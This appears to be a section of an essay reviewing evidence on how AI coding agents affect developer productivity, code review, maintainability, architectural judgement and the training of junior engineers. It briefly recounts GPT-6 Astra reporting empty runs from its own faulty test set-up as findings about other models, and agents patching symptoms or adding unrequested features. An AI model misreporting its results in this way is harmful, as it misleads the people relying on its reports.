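Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, estimated gains and found them only among experienced developers. They trained a classifier to recognise Python functions written by AI. The human examples were mainly functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. For the AI examples, one model described each human function in English and another wrote a new function from the description. They then applied the classifier to more than 30 million commits that about 160,000 developers made to open-source projects between 2019 and 2024.

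By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States. Newcomers to GitHub used it for 37% of their code and the most experienced users for 27%. Daniotti et al. compared each American developer's output in quarters when they used more AI with quarters when they used less, while allowing for general trends. Going from no AI to the 29% average was associated with 3.6% more commits overall and 6.2% more for senior developers. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant increase.

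Seniors who used AI also tried more new combinations of software libraries, which suggests they moved into unfamiliar kinds of work. Daniotti et al. think seniors gain more because they understand AI-written code faster and notice its mistakes.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, a preprint of the study, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) reasoned that heavier use of AI among less experienced programmers would, other things being equal, narrow the productivity gap between juniors and seniors. The later results, however, suggest that people can use AI more and still gain less from it.

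This evidence also has weaknesses. The preprint measures experience by the years since a developer's first recorded GitHub activity, so someone who programmed at a bank for twenty years before opening an account counts as a newcomer. Developers may also use more AI in quarters when they have more time for a project, which would make AI seem to raise productivity more than it does. The lack of a significant gain among early-career developers does not rule out a modest one, especially since errors in detecting AI code tend to make real effects look smaller.

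The data also end before coding agents became common. If experienced developers already gained more from the tools of 2024, the move to agents cannot fully explain why some studies find larger gains for experts.

### An experiment in which novices gained more

The randomised noughts-and-crosses experiment by Balepur and colleagues found the opposite. Students who knew more about web programming built more accurate games than those who knew less, but only when they used the limited chatbot. Nearly all the students with the agent did well, so the agent seems to have helped novices more.

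Part of this may be a ceiling effect, since students who could already build most of the game had little room to improve. On a harder task, the experts among them might have gained as much or more.

### How opposite gradients can both be right

Suppose a novice and an expert each have two tasks in the payment system. The first is to add a page that lists a shop's last 20 payments. The requirements are clear, and tests can check them. The second is to add refunds, which must reach the accounts without locking the shop's balance, although no test checks for the lock. The invented times in this table include correcting any mistakes:

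| Task | Novice by hand | Novice with agent | Expert by hand | Expert with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of payments | 8 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Refunds | 20 hours | 16 hours | 10 hours | 3 hours |

For the list, the agent replaces the reading and looking up that would have taken the novice most of the day. The novice saves seven hours, or 88%, and the expert saves an hour and a half, or 75%.

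To add refunds, the expert spends an hour writing down how the two services should exchange messages and what should happen if a message arrives twice. The agent takes half an hour, and the expert then checks the result for an hour and a half. The total is three hours, 70% less than without the agent. The novice asks the agent for refunds without specifying a design and gets a version that passes the tests but brings back the lock, so a reviewer rejects it. Each attempt takes the novice four hours, and only the fourth is acceptable. The total is 16 hours, 20% less than without the agent.

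The overall gap between novice and expert then depends on the mix of tasks. If each person does one task of each kind, the novice saves 39% of the total time and the expert 71%. If they do ten routine tasks for every task like the refunds, both save about 74%. The comparison also depends on whether savings are measured in percentages or hours. With one task of each kind, the novice saves 11 hours and the expert 8.5.

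The measured gain also depends on when researchers stop timing. If they stop when the tests pass, they record the novice's first attempt at refunds as finished after four hours instead of 20, a saving of 80%, even though the shop will discover the lock at its next sale. The novice then appears to gain more than the expert on both tasks.

The published studies differ in all these ways. In this table, a negative gradient means that less experienced people gain more, and a positive one means that more experienced people gain more or do better:

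| Study | Tool | Task | Measure of experience | Measure of output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Completion | Ordinary work at Microsoft | Job level, time at the company | Pull requests | Negative, but uncertain |
| Becker and colleagues, first trial | Chat and agents of early 2025 | Developers' own open-source projects | Familiarity with the task | Time taken | Negative |
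| Demirer and colleagues | Completion and agents | Work on GitHub | Earlier activity on GitHub | Coding activity | Negative |
| Balepur and colleagues | Agent or limited chatbot | Small web game | Quiz on web programming | Accuracy | Negative |
| Daniotti et al. | AI tools up to 2024 | Open-source Python | Years on GitHub | Commits | Positive |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | Ordinary work | Years of work | Share of agent code accepted | Positive, but not a measure of gain |
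| Anthropic | Claude Code | Users' own tasks | Knowledge of the task, as rated by Claude | Verified success | Positive, but no comparison without AI |

Only one of the three positive results, from Daniotti et al., concerns what people gained from AI, and it predates the widespread use of agents. The evidence that agents reversed which group gains more is therefore weak. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that people still get more out of an agent if they understand what they are asking for.

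Some results that seem to conflict may have the same cause. METR's developers slowed down most on tasks they knew well, while Anthropic's users succeeded most often on such tasks. People who know a task well can describe it precisely, which may help them succeed more often with an agent, but they may save less time because they can also do the task quickly by hand.

Summaries can hide such differences by treating all kinds of experience as the same. For example, *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) says the company trials of Copilot found little or no gain for senior developers who were familiar with their code, but the trials did not measure that familiarity.

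Seniors may also appear to gain less because they usually get more complex tasks. In three of the studies that Wittig and colleagues reviewed, AI helped less as tasks became more complex. *Vibe Coding* points out that none of the studies it reviewed compared older and newer models while keeping both experience and task complexity constant, so they cannot separate the effect of better tools from the effects of those two factors.

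Studies of individuals may also miss extra work for other people. In the refund example, the novice saves four hours, but a reviewer has to read three versions that do not work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found that code review takes longer after firms adopt agents. Part of a junior's measured gain may therefore be offset by the extra time a senior spends on review.

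### A trial that separates kinds of expertise

A trial by Stanford researchers could settle some of these questions. In *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, Bennett and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an IT services firm in India and expected about 5,000 to attend the one-day experiment. They registered the design and completed the experiment in August 2026, but the registry entry lists no results.

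The participants include developers, technical leaders and people in jobs such as sales who usually cannot code. One group works without AI, another has GitHub Copilot with Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and a third can also use the stronger Claude Sonnet and Opus. Everyone has two sessions of three and a half hours, with seven tasks in each. The tasks involve an application whose code the firm has never published, and hidden tests determine the scores.

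In one session, participants get precise written specifications. In the other, they get the same requirements in transcripts of interviews with a non-technical person, and must work out what to build. Bennett and colleagues predict that AI will help less when the requirements come from interviews.

Before the experiment, the researchers measured six kinds of expertise separately: coding knowledge, years of work, the share of the working week spent on similar tasks, skill with AI, reasoning ability and working memory. They predict that AI will help more as each rises. The trial can therefore show whether years of experience matter after accounting for coding knowledge. None of the studies in the table can show this for agents.

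People without coding skills always get AI in the trial, because the researchers considered it unfair to make them program without it. The analysis assumes that they would otherwise have scored zero, so it will overestimate their gain if some could have solved part of a task alone. The researchers also removed any task that the strongest model solved at the first attempt when given the written specification. A complete beginner could match an expert on those tasks by pasting in the instructions, so the trial may show experts gaining more, relative to novices, than they would in the firm's everyday work.

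## Why more code does not become as much more finished software

Writing code is only one stage in making software, and the later stages may not speed up with it. When a novice's agent produces three faulty versions of a refund feature, for example, somebody has to read all three. Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra output remains at each stage, from lines of code to published releases.

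### From lines of code to releases

The data cover more than 100,000 developers, who started using code completion in 2022 or agents in 2025. These are the average increases in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, relative to the matched developers from a year earlier:

| Output | Code completion | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
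| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 30% |

Commits increase cumulatively by about 40% with code completion, 140% with interactive agents added and 180% with autonomous agents as well. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. No group of developers went from no AI to all three kinds of tool during the study, so these totals hold only if the separate gains add up. The total for releases leaves out autonomous agents, because they cannot publish a release themselves.

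The percentages are averages of each developer's increase, which can differ from the increase in total output. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110. Their average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits.

Less active developers had the largest percentage gains, but the most active developers added more commits. With interactive agents, the least active quarter made 217% more commits, which is roughly one extra commit a week on top of about 0.4. The most active quarter made 62% more, or about 13 extra commits a week on top of about 21. The least active developers are not necessarily juniors.

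Some of the measured gain could come from people adopting a tool just as they become busier. To estimate this bias, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting increase in commits. People who began using Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on different computers, made about 23% more commits. Some of that increase may be a real benefit of Docker, so the bias is probably smaller than 23%. It could explain only a small part of the 109% gain for interactive agents.

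The release figures are less certain than the commit figures. A percentage increase can't be calculated from zero, so Demirer and colleagues left out everyone who had published nothing in the 11 weeks before adoption, which was most developers. If an agent helped one of them publish a first program, the figures would not include it. Results also varied by product, with 29% more releases among Claude Code users and almost no change among Codex users. Each release counts once whether it contains one new feature or ten, so some teams may be delivering more in each release.

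Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and the number of new Android apps recovered somewhat after a long decline. But in all three stores, total use of each month's new releases over their first three months did not rise. The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings in their first three months grew from 79% to 86%.

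The additional apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to find and try them. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell which. They also measured use by ratings and downloads, which are poor measures of how much an app helps its users. App stores also do not include software that companies build for themselves, such as a payment system.

### Why the gains shrink

In Demirer and colleagues' production-line model, the gain shrinks at each stage by an amount that depends on the elasticity of substitution, s. The value of s describes how easily incoming work, such as code, can replace the effort added at that stage, such as review. If s is high, a team can make up for less review with more code. If s is close to zero, the team needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame.

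A simplified case, with one stage and equal weights, shows how this works:

Y = (0.5·A^r + 0.5·H^r)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

Y is finished output, A is the supply of code, and H is human effort. All three start at 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate s at 0.25, so r is −3. If agents double the supply of code while human effort stays the same, A^r falls to 1/8, and Y becomes (0.0625 + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. Twice the code therefore produces about 21% more finished software.

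Eight times as much code produces only about 26% more finished software. As the amount of code, A, grows, its term shrinks towards zero and output, Y, approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or about 1.26. More code alone therefore cannot raise output by more than 26%.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a version to their data with six stages, from lines of code to releases, and a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5 on incoming work. They chose the weight and the elasticity to match the results for code completion, which speeds up only the writing of code. Starting from 228% more lines, the fitted formula predicts about 54% more files (the measured increase was 51%), 30% more commits (36%), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%).

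This is a good fit, but a formula with two adjustable numbers can often come close to five results. The comparison with agents is more informative, because even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9% in the fitted model, yet releases rose by 20% with interactive agents. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers or, with autonomous agents, by preparing whole pull requests.

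The limit can therefore move as agents do more of the work. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. The study's data end in March 2026, so they cannot show whether review and release have since caught up with the extra commits.

### What this means for review and design skill

If the model is roughly right, human effort becomes more valuable as code becomes more plentiful. In the equal-weights case, 25% more human effort raises output by 10% with the original supply of code and by 25% with eight times as much code.

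The extra effort can come from skill as well as longer hours. One engineer may see from a diagram in ten minutes that refunds will lock a shop's balance, while a colleague would need a day of testing to find out. That day might have made little difference to the release date when the team wrote all its code by hand, but it could be most of the delay when an agent writes the code in an hour.

Demirer and colleagues do not measure architectural judgement. They mention architectural decisions as a possible stage in their model, but have no data on them. Human effort in the model includes everything between writing code and releasing it, from testing to writing release notes. A team that can release only after a weekly approval meeting would therefore show the same pattern as a team without a good designer, although better architectural judgement would help only the second team.

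The model also assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. But developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, and output could then rise by more than 26%. Firms could also hire more reviewers. Shrinking gains are therefore evidence that something other than code is scarce, but not that it is senior engineers.

### Who does the reviewing

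If review holds up releases, reviewers should be getting busier. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, looked for this in open-source projects owned by Microsoft. GitHub's preview of Copilot, launched in June 2021, officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. Xu and colleagues compared 1,660 projects that mainly used these languages with 1,095 that used others, such as Java and C++, over the year before the launch and the year after.

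Projects in the supported languages gained 17.7% more lines of code and 4.3% more pull requests than they would have otherwise. For a given number of pull requests, developers also added 2.4% more commits after submission, usually because a reviewer had asked for changes. Xu and colleagues treat this rework as a sign of lower quality, although stricter reviewers would have the same effect.

The change differed between developers. Xu and colleagues defined core developers as the quarter who had made the most commits before the launch. After the launch, these developers reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits.

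The figures in Xu and colleagues' paper cast doubt on its conclusion that experienced developers had to give up coding to check other people's work. The paper estimates that a core developer did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. For reviews to explain the whole fall, each extra review would have had to displace about 16 commits.

Part of the fall may have nothing to do with Copilot. People selected for an unusually busy or quiet year tend to return to their usual level of activity the next year. The comparison with other languages removes this effect if it compares core developers with core developers, but the published equations do not make clear that it does. Xu and colleagues also could not see who used Copilot. The evidence that reviewing rose more among core developers than among others is weak too, as it is significant only at the 10% level.

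*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) also found more reviewing after Copilot arrived. Core developers did about 6% more reviews in total, and each merged pull request received about 7% more comments. The number of core developers who reviewed code rose by nearly 4%, while reviews per reviewer rose by less than 2%. More people were sharing the work, which does not fit Xu and colleagues' description of a "shrinking pool of experts".

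Xu and colleagues also cite a study by Hoffmann and colleagues that found the opposite shift, with Copilot users spending more of their effort on coding and less on managing projects. Copilot therefore probably increased total review in open source, but whether it turned experienced programmers into full-time reviewers is much less certain.

All these results concern code completion. Agents produce far more code, and Chen and Stratton found that reviews take longer after firms adopt agents, which suggests that the burden has grown.

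### Whether AI-assisted code slows later work

Review takes time once, before the team merges a change. If AI-assisted code is also harder to maintain, the team will lose more time whenever it changes the system. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied this in 806 open-source projects that began using Cursor, most of them between August 2024 and March 2025. The study identified these projects by their files of instructions for Cursor and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that had no such files.

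In the first month, the projects made 55% more commits than expected and added three to five times as many lines. Both gains disappeared after two months. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 42%. These increases lasted longer than the gains in output.

However, warnings and complexity are both totals for a whole project, so they tend to rise as it grows. A further analysis that accounts for growth found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by 9%. The extra warnings therefore seem to come mainly from having more code, but the code also seems to have become somewhat more complicated than it needed to be.

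He and colleagues also report that doubling a project's complexity reduces the number of lines added the following month by 64.5%, but their coefficient of −0.718 implies a reduction of 39% (1 − 2^−0.718). By the same formula, the 42% rise in complexity would reduce new lines by about 22%. That reduction is substantial, but too small to explain why the whole gain disappeared. According to the same analysis, complexity would have to more than quadruple to cancel the gain.

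More likely, many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and stopped, an explanation He and colleagues also consider. Projects kept some of their extra speed in months when developers were still updating Cursor's instructions. But this comparison favours Cursor, because somebody must have been working on the project in any month with an update.

Most of these projects were also small. Half had no more than three contributors, so output could fall sharply if one person lost interest. Demirer and colleagues, who followed developers rather than projects, found gains that lasted at least 30 weeks. In their data, a developer who left one project for another would still count as productive. Most of their agent users also had newer tools, since Cursor made its agent the default only in February 2025.

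### When another developer takes over

Warnings and complexity scores are indirect signs of how hard code is to change. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested that difficulty directly by asking developers to extend code that other people had written with or without AI. The 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on RecipeFinder, a small Java web application, between October 2024 and January 2025.

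In the first phase, participants submitted 76 solutions, 39 of them written with an AI assistant such as GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The AI users' median completion time was 30.7% shorter. Borg and colleagues assigned AI only to people who already liked working with it, so this part of the study was not a randomised trial, and the AI users may have differed from the others in speed or care.

In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The median time was 136 minutes for AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for code written without AI. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), and the quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either.

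The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The next developer might therefore have needed up to about a fifth more time with AI-assisted code, but a much larger slowdown is unlikely on a task like this. This is good evidence against the claim that code becomes hard to maintain whenever AI helps write it.

The study by Borg and colleagues does not show that code written with AI is as easy to maintain as code written without it. They had wanted 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. About half the participants did not finish in one sitting, so many of the times are their own estimates. Only solutions that passed the acceptance tests went on to the second phase, which may have removed some of the worst code. The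 study randomized who received which solution but not who used AI to write it, so if better programmers tended to choose AI, their skill could have hidden a harmful effect.

The result also conflicts less with He and colleagues' findings than it appears to. Much of the deterioration in the Cursor projects came from the amount of new code. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, the median AI-assisted solution added 123 lines and the median solution without AI added 166, so the next developer usually had no more to read. Exceptions included one AI user who added 10,788 lines, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large library. If agents lead teams to keep much more code than they need, maintenance could become harder even if each line is as good as before.

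Everyone in the second phase was also new to the code. In most teams, some of the people who wrote a system later maintain it, and those who wrote it by hand may remember more of it. The experiment therefore does not measure cognitive debt. The second group of developers also had to work without AI, whereas most maintainers now have it.

For architecture, the size of the application matters most. RecipeFinder already had a structure, and participants added a feature to it in a few hours. They did not have to divide it between teams, keep it running under heavy traffic or replace a database that other systems relied on. A developer could extend a payment system that locks the shop's balance just as quickly as one that does not, and the difference would appear only when a large shop held a sale. To detect such mistakes, an experiment would have to leave the systems in use for years, with changing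 requirements and new staff, and record how much work each later change took.

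## Whether agents can make architectural decisions themselves

If agents can supply architectural judgement, it matters less that fewer people acquire it. That judgement draws on three abilities: recalling established facts about architecture, choosing a good design for a particular system, and keeping a system coherent through years of changes. Current models can clearly recall the facts. There is less evidence on the other two, and it is more mixed.

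### Knowing the textbook answer

*SAKE* (Santilli, Daghero and Moghaddam, 2026) tests what models know with 2,154 four-option multiple-choice questions on eight topics from two standard textbooks. Eleven models answered between 91% and 94% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

The models did best on questions about quality attributes such as performance and security (98% on average) and worst on choosing how to achieve them (just under 90%). On the latter, average accuracy fell from about 95% for questions of up to 134 words to about 86% for those of more than 266. Santilli and colleagues think longer scenarios make more of the wrong answers look plausible. If so, the models may do worse on real systems, which take far more than 266 words to describe.

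But the published percentages imply that the shortest group contained only 39 questions. A language model had also lengthened some of the scenarios, which may have made them ambiguous. The tested models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first, so the test may understate their ability.

A multiple-choice question also reveals much of the problem. In a question about the payment failure, the test-taker would read that every transaction is waiting for the same row and choose from four remedies. The engineer in that example needed to think of the row before the sale, when nobody had mentioned it. Santilli and colleagues accept this limit and describe a high score as "a necessary first filter".

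### Choosing a design and living with it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) tests what happens when agents have to build on their own designs. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight steps. The agent writes a program for the first step, then extends it at each later step without knowing what the steps after that will require. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. The second step adds two more programming languages and the last adds another three, so an agent that designed the tool only for Python has to redo much of it.

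None of the 15 models passed every step of any problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of the 196 steps. This figure understates the agents' ability, because passing a step also requires passing all the tests from earlier steps, so one small mistake can make a program fail every later step. GPT 5.5 got the main functions right in 67% of steps.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity found in its most tangled functions. They give each function a mass:

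mass = C × √L

C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the combined mass of all functions with more than ten paths, divided by the mass of the whole program.

Suppose a payment program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. An agent then adds a payment method. If it adds branches to the large function, bringing it to 30 paths and 144 lines, erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64. If it writes another small function instead, erosion falls to 200/420, or 0.48.

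Erosion increased in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 open-source Python projects. It averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in the open-source projects. But the result depended heavily on the model and its instructions. Erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5, while it rose slightly between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7. When the prompt listed bad habits to avoid, GPT 5.5 averaged 0.21, below the open-source average, but it passed only 9.2% of the steps. Such prompts also did little to stop code from getting worse as the steps went on.

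This is the most direct evidence that agents, left alone, make design choices that cause trouble later. But it covers only a few steps in small programs, and nobody reviewed the code between steps. Erosion is also only loosely related to architecture, since a payment system can consist entirely of short, tidy functions and still lock the shop's balance.

Agents can also make architectural decisions without anyone noticing. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) reports that Konrad and colleagues found that a prompt's wording alone could make agents structure the same system differently. They use the term "vibe architecting" for agents making such decisions without anyone reviewing them. In the 2026 paper's own experiment, instructions changed only one of two architectures, while an AI reviewer that considered which pieces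 of code belonged together changed both. AI might therefore take over some of the reviewing that senior engineers do, although changing a design does not necessarily improve it.

### Six months in established projects

In ordinary projects, where people and agents work together, the structure seems to deteriorate less. In *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, Larsen and Moghaddam (2026) followed 74 open-source Java projects for up to six months after they began using agents, and compared them with 77 similar projects. They counted four kinds of structural fault, such as circular dependencies between packages.

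The number of faults rose by 1.1% relative to the comparison projects, which is indistinguishable from no change (95% interval about −8% to +11%). The amount of code grew by 12.8%, so faults per line fell, but Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling this an improvement because the projects had as many faults as before and more code.

He et al. had found that code became more complicated in projects that adopted Cursor. Both results could be right if agents write complicated code within each part of a system but respect the boundaries between parts. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest this explanation but did not test it.

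In these projects, developers had mostly set the boundaries before they began using agents, and they could still correct what the agents did. The study therefore shows that teams can use agents for six months without obvious damage to an existing structure, but not whether agents would have designed a good structure themselves. The method also detects only faults that appear in a map of dependencies, and Segment's 140 services might have looked orderly on such a map.

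### What a senior engineer had to correct

Böckeler, who has programmed for more than 20 years, used several agents on existing code in early 2025. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (Böckeler, 2025) groups the agents' mistakes by how far the damage would spread.

Some mistakes only slowed Böckeler down. In one case, an agent attributed a failed build to the wrong setting, and Böckeler recognised the real cause from earlier projects. Other mistakes would have caused the team problems within weeks. When a build ran out of memory, for example, an agent raised the memory limit without investigating why the build needed so much. Böckeler's experience mattered most for catching the worst mistakes, which would have made the code harder to change but might have stayed hidden for months because the code still worked. Agents duplicated existing components, wrote redundant tests and built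 elaborate features that nobody needed.

Later models still make some of the same mistakes. In Orlanski and colleagues' tests, which included models from as late as spring 2026, 44% of the agents' lines were redundant or duplicated, compared with 19% in the open-source projects. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight steps.

Agents also still misdiagnose problems. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models but gave them too little room to answer. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, which GPT-6 Astra reported as a finding about the models' abilities. A person who had run such experiments before would probably have suspected the set-up, as Böckeler suspected the build.

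Böckeler expected that within a year AI might assist with 90% of the code in some teams, but would not write that much by itself. Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 fit this expectation. According to Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Steering an agent can mean rejecting its database design or just telling it which button to move, so the share of changes that needed architectural judgement may be lower than 88%.

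### Tests from late 2026

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that accompanied Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The benchmark is closer to a test of architectural judgement than one that only checks whether code works, because maintainers also reject working code that does not fit their project. But they may also reject changes for many smaller reasons, so not every failed change is an architectural failure. Maintainers also cannot know, when they approve a change, how it will turn out in three years.

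Epoch AI, the research organisation where Hong and colleagues work, tested models on its employees' own tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics. In October, the two best models met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Epoch had dropped a chart-making task because a model could already do it, so this average slightly understates what the models can do. The two models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work that required judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the employee standard.

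METR's tests show a similar gap between coding and judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

None of this work is software architecture, but the same gap is likely there for a reason. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and is easiest when a computer can check them immediately. A computer can run a payment system under simulated traffic and reward designs that keep working, so agents could plausibly learn to avoid the locked balance. It is much harder to reward a design for being easy to change five years later. Models may therefore learn to prevent sudden failures well before they learn to prevent slow ones like Segment's.

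### Goals, context and accountability

People who think human judgement will remain necessary often argue that people must set the goals, know the context and be accountable for the results. Someone has to decide whether the accounts may lag a few seconds behind the charges, and know that shops have already filed their tax reports. If the system charges customers twice, the company has to answer for it, because an agent cannot.

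These are good reasons to keep people involved, but they do not show that those people need architectural judgement. The head of accounts could say whether a delay of a few seconds is acceptable, if the agent asks. A team can write down what it knows about the tax reports. Company directors are already accountable for systems they could not have designed.

The argument is stronger if agents often fail to ask the right question, because someone then has to notice that the design depends on an unchecked assumption. Noticing this is a large part of what a good architect does. Holding someone accountable for approving a design also does little good if they cannot tell whether it is sound. In Claude Code sessions, users still make most of the planning decisions, but this may be as much from habit as from necessity.

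### The case that agents will soon replace the judgement

The main counterargument is that agents are improving very fast. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, uses METR's measure of the longest software tasks a model can complete about half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. In January 2026 the best model managed tasks of about five hours, and Cotra's middle forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, though the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66.

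In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If that pace continues, a weakness found in this year's models is poor evidence about the agents that today's beginners will work with in ten years.

Some observers think agents have already caught up with good engineers. The newsletter Latent Space tried GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks and counted it among a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* compares Fable 5.2 to an engineer ranked above senior and reports that it has built an operating system from scratch. That takes a great deal of design, but operating systems are among the most thoroughly documented kinds of software, and a new one has no existing customers or undocumented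 exceptions to accommodate.

Progress is also uneven across fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on a benchmark of 11 fields but calls it bad at software engineering. An agent that can complete longer tasks does not necessarily have better judgement, either. Deciding to split a payment system may take an afternoon, but the consequences are hard to foresee.

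Agents could also reduce the need for judgement by making mistakes easier to fix. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete "otherwise-infeasible software migrations", which move a system to a new design or technology. If Segment could have merged its 140 services in a week, its original decision to split them would have mattered far less.

Agents will probably take over routine architectural decisions first, where many similar systems exist and failures appear quickly. Current evidence does not support leaving agents in charge of unusual, long-lived systems, but it is too weak to predict that people will still be needed there in ten years.

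### An experiment that could decide between them

A direct test would start with incomplete requirements for a realistic system and compare designs made by an agent alone, an agent with a junior engineer, and an agent with a senior engineer. The same agents would then maintain all the systems through changes that the designers had not seen, including new features, heavy traffic and the failure of an outside service. Researchers would record how much work each change took and what broke.

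If the designs made with seniors were no easier to change and no more reliable than those made by agents alone, the fourth premise would be in serious doubt. If seniors improved the designs and juniors did not, experience would still add something that agents lack. Because agents work quickly, researchers could simulate several years of changes in a few weeks. They could also repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether the seniors' advantage was shrinking. Simulated changes would still miss some of what happens to real systems, so researchers should also compare systems that agents and people have designed for real customers.

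## Who trains the next senior engineers, and how

Teams cannot yet leave agents in charge of unusual, long-lived systems, so they still need people who can tell a good design from a bad one. Today's senior engineers will eventually retire, and somebody has to train their replacements. The fifth premise is that firms will not do enough of this training, although they would all like to hire engineers whom someone else has trained.

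### What a junior costs

The economist Gary Becker explained that a firm has little reason to pay for training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the person once the training is over. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano writes that employers get round this by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. A law firm, for example, can charge clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts.

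Suppose a junior engineer costs a firm $100,000 a year and produces work worth $70,000 in the first year and $110,000 in the second. The firm loses $30,000 and then gains $10,000, so it is down $20,000 after two years. If the engineer then brings in $30,000 a year more than they cost, the firm recovers that loss eight months into the third year.

Suppose seniors with agents can do most of the junior's work. The firm then gains only what the junior adds beyond what the team would have produced anyway. If that is 20 in the first year and 40 in the second, the firm loses 80 and then 60. The net cost is 140, which takes four years and eight months to recover at 30 a year.

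AI can make juniors much more productive and still give firms less reason to hire them. With an agent, the junior in this example might do work worth 120 in their first year, but if the seniors could have got 100 of that from agents with hardly any extra effort, the junior adds only 20.

If a fifth of trained engineers leave at the end of each year, the firm can expect to earn a total of 150 from each one (30 ÷ 0.2). That easily covered training when it cost 20, but it barely covers the cost of 140. If a quarter leave each year, the expected total is 120, and the firm loses money on the average trainee. It would do better to hire engineers trained elsewhere, as long as other firms keep training them.

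These figures are invented. Agents could also make training more worthwhile. If they raised what the firm earns on a trained engineer from 30 to 70 a year, the firm would recover its training cost of 140 in two years, but only if rivals did not bid up the engineer's salary by the same amount.

Some of what a junior engineer learns is useful only to the firm that teaches it. Knowing why a payment system sends messages instead of locking a shop's balance is worth more to the company that runs the system than to a rival, while the ability to design the next system well is worth about as much to either. A firm therefore has more reason to teach juniors about its own systems than to teach them architectural judgement, although they may learn both from the same work.

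### Apprentices who cannot pay

In principle, juniors could pay for their training by accepting lower wages. But to bring the net cost in the example back down to 20, the firm would have to cut the junior's cost from 100 a year to 40, and few people could live on the resulting wage. Banks are also unlikely to lend against a skill they cannot inspect or repossess.

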